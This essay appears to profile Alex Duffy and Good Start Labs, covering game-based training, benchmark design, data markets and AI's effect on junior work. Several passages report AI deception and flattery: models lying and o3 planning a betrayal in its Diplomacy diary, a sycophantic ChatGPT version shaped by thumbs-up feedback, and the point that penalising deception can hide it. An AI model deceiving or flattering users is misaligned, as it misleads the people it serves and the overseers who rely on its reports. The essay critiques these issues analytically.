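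According to NerdHeadz, the team trained a 30-billion-parameter model in two ways. In the first, the model saw a position and chose a move. In the second, it worked as an agent, using tools to explore the game over many steps before it acted. Both methods made it better at 1830, but only the second raised its score on Finance-Agent, a benchmark in which a model searches a database, writes functions and calculates answers. AI Engineer more cautiously describes "apparent improvements" in research on corporate filings and notes that this does not prove transfer in general.

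Both methods used the same game, so comparing them helps show what caused the gain. If knowledge of railroads and shares had produced it, the simpler training should have helped with finance too. This suggests that practice in using tools and working through many steps made the difference. NerdHeadz also presents the transfer as surprising because the game never mentions finance explicitly, but players of 1830 spend much of their time buying and selling shares, so the game is closer to the benchmark than Diplomacy is to customer support.

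The experiment still needs a comparison with a model that received the same kind of agent training without a game. A project described by Snorkel AI, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, suggests that such a model would do well. Snorkel AI's partners trained a model on simple questions about single tables of data. The model learned habits such as looking at a table before searching it and trying again after an error, and its results then improved on harder financial analysis. Snorkel AI has a product to promote, but the finding shows that a model can improve at financial research without playing any game. Training on 1830 would have to produce better results than this cheaper alternative to justify the cost of building the game.

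All three experiments make transfer plausible. Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence because they describe their methods in detail and compare their model with one trained on mathematics, though their games are far simpler than anything Good Start Labs sells. The evidence for the company's own environments comes from two results, and their published summaries omit the size of the gain on practical work.

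### The company in late 2026

Good Start Labs has its headquarters in Brooklyn and an office in Toronto. Inovia's account of its investment in the company mentions no round after October 2025. Good Start Labs has kept adding games and has released *gin-rummy-dream*, a card-playing system that learned by playing against itself.

Good Start Labs also has a connection to Arkadium, an online games company with 22 million monthly players. Arkadium has set up a division, GameLab, to supply game data and tests to AI developers. GameLab's *We're helping AI become Real World Ready* names Google DeepMind and Meta AI as partners and gives Good Start Labs "special thanks", but doesn't explain what Good Start Labs contributed.

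Investors have put far more money into General Intuition, which takes a different approach to game data by training models on video clips of people playing games. The company has raised more than $650 million in total, some of it from General Catalyst (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*).

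## Public views on benchmarks, honesty, data and work

Duffy has repeatedly argued in his essays, talks and interviews that AI gets good at whatever people choose to measure and collect data on, so AI developers should not be the only ones choosing. He has a commercial interest in this idea, because Good Start Labs sells tests and training data.

### Benchmarks

Duffy (2025) gave the talk *Benchmarks Are Memes* at the AI Engineer World's Fair shortly before AI Diplomacy launched. He used "meme" in the biologist Richard Dawkins's original sense of an idea that spreads from person to person. The programmer Simon Willison had been asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Other people liked the test, and in May 2025 Google mentioned it in its developer conference keynote.

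Duffy described the life cycle of a benchmark. Someone thinks of a test, the idea spreads, developers train or test their models on it, and eventually most models do so well that the test no longer separates them. SuperGLUE, an older set of language tasks, had reached the end of this cycle. Pokémon was in the middle, since models could play it with some help. A test of whether video generators could show a person counting aloud from one to ten was at the beginning. Google's generator, which Duffy considered the best, still struggled with it. He expected the next year's models to do better.

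In his launch essay for Every, Duffy wrote that developers work towards whatever measure people consider important, so the choice of measure shapes the technology. He told the conference audience that someone in the room would create a test that developers would use within five years, and that this power carried responsibility.

As a warning, Duffy cited a version of ChatGPT that agreed with users however bad their ideas were. He said OpenAI had judged it by users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. AI Engineer corrects him in its write-up of the talk, saying that by OpenAI's account, user feedback was one signal among several changes that interacted. The corrected story still supports his point that an easily collected measure can reward something nobody wanted.

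Duffy wants benchmarks to have five qualities. They should be multifaceted, so that several strategies can succeed, and accessible, so that small models can take part and ordinary people can follow them. They should be generative, meaning good attempts become training data. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, developers can train the next one on those successes until it succeeds 90% of the time. Benchmarks should also be evolutionary, getting harder as models improve, and experiential, resembling real situations.

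The generative quality conflicts with the others because training on a test makes its scores weaker evidence. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End*, describes scores rising while users notice no improvement. Games offer some protection because opponents change, but a model can still learn one game's map and its usual opponents' habits.

Duffy argued most strongly for games in his August 2025 essay for Every on coaching models like athletes. He wrote that an athlete can credibly claim to be the best in the world because sport has rules, standings and recordings to study. In his view, benchmarks "only check facts", whereas games show behaviour that a coach can correct. He thought the Diplomacy games showed how well a model responds to instructions, how quickly it works and whether it copes with complexity. As the board filled up, o3 made only slightly more errors, while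 smaller models made many more.

The contrast between games and benchmarks is too sharp. In a talk two months earlier, Duffy had praised SWE-bench, a benchmark of software tasks, for imitating real work. Games can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure, as ordinary tests sometimes do. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do*, criticises GPQA, a science test that supposedly measures "graduate-level reasoning", because its 448 multiple-choice questions don't test reasoning. A Diplomacy score likewise measures strategy or trustworthiness only if it predicts what a model does elsewhere. Duffy wrote that a model's response to coaching shows how it will handle a real task, but the games alone can't establish that. AI Engineer is more cautious and treats the results as descriptions of particular games, not of fixed personalities.

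Worn-out tests may also matter less than Duffy suggests. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, by members of its benchmarking team, argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems. Every model answers the same questions on a fixed test, which makes scores easier to compare than in a game against changing opponents. However, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* supports Duffy on realism. Benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which favours tidy tasks with clear answers. Moving closer to real work means sacrificing some rigour and convenience, which Duffy's list doesn't mention.

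Duffy also wants tests of ethics, society and art, which he says will be opinionated and need expert judgement. A tester could ask a model for an enjoyable video game that is deliberate about what it teaches, instead of the shortest solution to a puzzle. He thinks teachers, journalists, finance professionals and other specialists should help define good behaviour. He gives the example of his mother, a yoga teacher. They asked five models seven questions, and she preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then wrote a prompt to fix what she disliked, and she uses it to adapt sessions for people with ailments.

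This is a sensible way to choose a tool, but her preference doesn't show that the advice is medically sound. Specialists also disagree. If a test can shape a model that millions of people use, someone has to decide which teacher or journalist writes it, and Duffy's proposal doesn't include a way to make that choice.

Duffy hopes people will learn from the models too. In November 2025 he gave the example of professional Go players, whose ratings had seemed to level off for decades and then rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top player in 2016. But AlphaGo was a specialised system that played better than its human opponents. The general-purpose models in AI Diplomacy still gave many invalid orders, so a strong human player had much less to learn from them.

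### Honesty and alignment

Models are supposed to lie in Diplomacy. In Every's October 2025 interview, Shipper asked how a developer could use a game like this to judge whether a model can be trusted in situations where it shouldn't lie.

Duffy replied that each developer has to choose what it wants, and offered his honesty check, which rewards a model for keeping its promises. Shipper asked whether honesty learned in the game would carry over to other situations. Duffy said that developers need to be able to rely on what a model writes in its diary or its reasoning, a problem he said Anthropic was working on. He then turned to research on how models store ideas. As models grow, he said, they stop keeping a separate notion of "large" for each language and form a single concept. He suggested that a model told to approach Diplomacy like customer service might therefore practise something it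 could use in real customer service.

This is a hypothesis about why skills might transfer. If training in a game affects a model's general concepts, rewarding betrayal could make the model more deceptive elsewhere. Without that effect, rewarding honesty in the game would do little for honesty outside it. Duffy needs the good habits to transfer without the bad ones, and he gave no reason to expect that.

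The honesty check is also narrow. Comparing promises with orders catches broken promises, but it misses misleading hints and true statements chosen to deceive. A model could pass by promising less. IT Revolution, which publishes talks on technology, has published a warning that penalising deception can make it harder to detect.

Researchers could answer Shipper's question by training one copy of a model to win at Diplomacy and another to keep its promises, and leaving a third as it was. They would then give all three an unrelated job in which lying would help, such as selling a used car with a known fault. Duffy mentioned no such experiment in the interview. Without one, the game can show that a model is able to plan a lie and carry it out, but not how often it would lie at work.

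Duffy mostly uses "alignment" to mean that a model fits people's intentions and preferences. In his November 2025 essay, he wanted models to keep up with changing preferences, such as what people find funny, and summed up the aim as "AI that does what we need, when we need it". AI safety researchers also use the word for the harder problem of whether a model has acquired goals its developers never intended and might pursue them when nobody is checking.

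The agreeable version of ChatGPT shows the limits of Duffy's definition, because it gave people answers they approved of and he still called the result "problematic". A developer therefore has to separate what users like at the time from what they would want on reflection. Summify's *Launching AI Diplomacy*, a summary of Duffy's June 2025 interview with the podcast Latent Space, contains nothing on catastrophic risk or regulation, and he has no known public statements on either subject.

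### The market for data

In the November essay, Duffy wrote that models do well where they have seen many good examples and badly where they have not. In legal research, for instance, AI tools had invented facts and entire cases, and lawyers who trusted them faced fines. He argued that developers had already gathered what was publicly available on the internet, so further progress would need new data, which could come from games or experts.

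In *The Market for Making AI Better*, an April 2026 essay for Every, Duffy challenged investors who expect the biggest models to win. He reported that a small model trained on fewer than 2,000 examples from lawyers, bankers and consultants had beaten all but the best leading models on corporate legal work, at a fraction of the price. He also noted that Reddit, Shutterstock and News Corp make hundreds of millions of dollars a year by licensing data to AI companies, and that these contracts were growing by about 20% a year.

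Ordinary companies might also profit from selling their data. A data supplier emailed a friend of Duffy's to ask how many files the friend's company kept in Dropbox and how many customer support tickets it had processed, and offered to pay for the data. Duffy acknowledges in the essay that his own company sells data to AI developers.

The legal result supports a narrower conclusion than his challenge to the investors suggests. The best large models still outperformed the small one, which was built on an open-source model already trained on far more than 2,000 examples. Expert data can evidently produce a cheap specialist model for a well-defined job, but it builds on large-scale training rather than replacing it. The licensing figures come from companies with enormous archives, so they are weak evidence of what a firm with a few years of support tickets could charge.

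Such records may also lose value quickly. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Cai argued that a dataset depreciates as models improve, because examples that were once difficult may no longer teach them much. The code of a defunct start-up is a finite snapshot, without the new decisions that a working business keeps producing. Cai also alleged that suppliers routinely sell manufactured examples as records of real work. A company selling data would therefore do better with a steady supply of verifiable records than with an old archive.

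It would also have to protect the customers and staff who appear in those records. Duffy mentions that Mercor, a large data supplier, had just lost four terabytes of data to hackers.

More broadly, Duffy argues in the essay that whoever leads this market may shape whose history and principles inform AI. He makes the same argument about benchmarks. But a market supplies what AI developers will pay for, which favours lawyers and bankers over yoga teachers, so it is an unreliable way to give more kinds of people a say.

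### Beginners at work

In October 2025, Duffy told Shipper he worried that AI could make it harder for beginners to gain experience. He said AI makes an expert 10 or 100 times more powerful, but it also does the work of a junior. Companies used to pay beginners to do routine tasks, and beginners learned by doing them. If AI does those tasks more cheaply, it is unclear who will pay people to make mistakes and improve. Duffy thought this partly explained poor job figures for new graduates, but he said the concern might be overblown.

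Shipper was "so not worried". He argued that a 23-year-old with ChatGPT and some mentoring could do work that was previously out of reach, and that companies would soon see that not hiring such people was a mistake. He said beginners would still learn, because they would have to fix the AI's errors. He would even choose an ambitious beginner over an equally ambitious person with experience, who would have habits to unlearn. He gave Duffy and a 23-year-old who had transformed his father's cemetery business in Indiana as examples, and Duffy answered, "Maybe."

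Shipper's argument depends on beginners being able to spot the errors, which often takes skill they lack. He also cites two success stories but leaves out everyone who was never hired. Duffy gave no figures, and graduate hiring can fall for many reasons.

Every's experience suggests the worry is real in software. Every (2026) says that Kieran Klaassen, who runs its email app, stopped writing code by hand in 2025 and spent his days instructing a coding agent in plain English. Shipper has since told Platformer that AI writes essentially all of the company's code. A junior programmer there would have to learn mainly by directing and checking an AI.

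Duffy tentatively suggests some form of apprenticeship as a remedy, in which people learn quickly on work they care about. He said that caring makes them attend to what separates good work from bad. Apprentices have usually covered part of the cost of their training by doing simple jobs cheaply, but AI takes over those jobs. An employer who pays for the training anyway may lose the trained worker to a competitor. Apprenticeship is a plausible way to teach beginners, but it doesn't answer Duffy's own question about who pays.

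He was more hopeful about experienced staff. He thought companies that cut too many jobs might end up competing with small groups of the people they had let go. He expected the change to be "a little rocky".

### Disclosure and public trust

Every's author page for Duffy lists a 27 April 2025 essay, *Disclaimer: AI Generated*, subtitled "Responsibility versus transparency in the AI era". A publisher can disclose that AI helped with a text without making a named person responsible for it, or do the reverse. The company's *Editorial Guidelines* give Lee and Shipper final responsibility for everything it publishes. Every's *In Defense of AI Writing* also discloses that AI ghostwrote most of a popular article by Mike Taylor, its head of tech consulting.

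UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes research from 2022 in which people trusted a news story 7 to 14 percentage points less when it was labeled "AI-generated", whether the story was true or false. The label didn't help readers identify the false stories, and it gave honest writers a reason not to disclose their use of AI. The loss of trust may also depend on who the writer is. Fortune (2026) argued that people accept a billionaire financier's use of AI in an op-ed but treat most other writers' use of it as a scandal.

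Still, readers may want a label for reasons other than accuracy. Many believe that writing is a form of thinking, and they may want to know who did the thinking, which they can't tell from the fact that an editor takes responsibility for the text.

Duffy argues that the people who use AI fear it least, because they see where it fails and how it can help. He told Shipper that a knowledge gap was growing between these users and everyone else, and said Willison and the computer scientist Andrew Ng had observed the same thing. He thought the AI Diplomacy stream had made AI less frightening to viewers from the gaming world, who could watch the models make mistakes.

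Even if the pattern is real, using AI may not be the cause, since people who fear AI are less likely to try it. Duffy had no measurements of how viewers felt before and after the stream. Some viewers might reasonably have become more worried after watching o3 plan a betrayal in its diary.

Duffy's reports from Google's annual conference show his growing concern. In Every's *Google’s AI Vision* (2025), he described two surprisingly emotional days and wrote that AI might make the world "more human, not less". A year later, in Every's *Notes From the Foothills of the Singularity* (2026), he wrote that most people didn't think automation was worth investing in, and that convincing society it was worthwhile was one of the biggest hurdles. He presented the AI race as one between progress and public trust, and quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying the industry had to show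 the benefits "more clearly and more concretely".

This treats distrust largely as a failure to demonstrate benefits, but people can see the benefits and still object to the harms. The same report mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had talked about AI's potential to decimate entry-level jobs. Few people know the technology better, so familiarity doesn't always remove fear. In November 2025, Duffy had given a firmer basis for trust when he wrote that AI could not be used in healthcare, legal research or financial advice unless it was reliable. By that standard, the public is right to be cautious about unreliable systems, and should sometimes become more cautious as it gets to know them.
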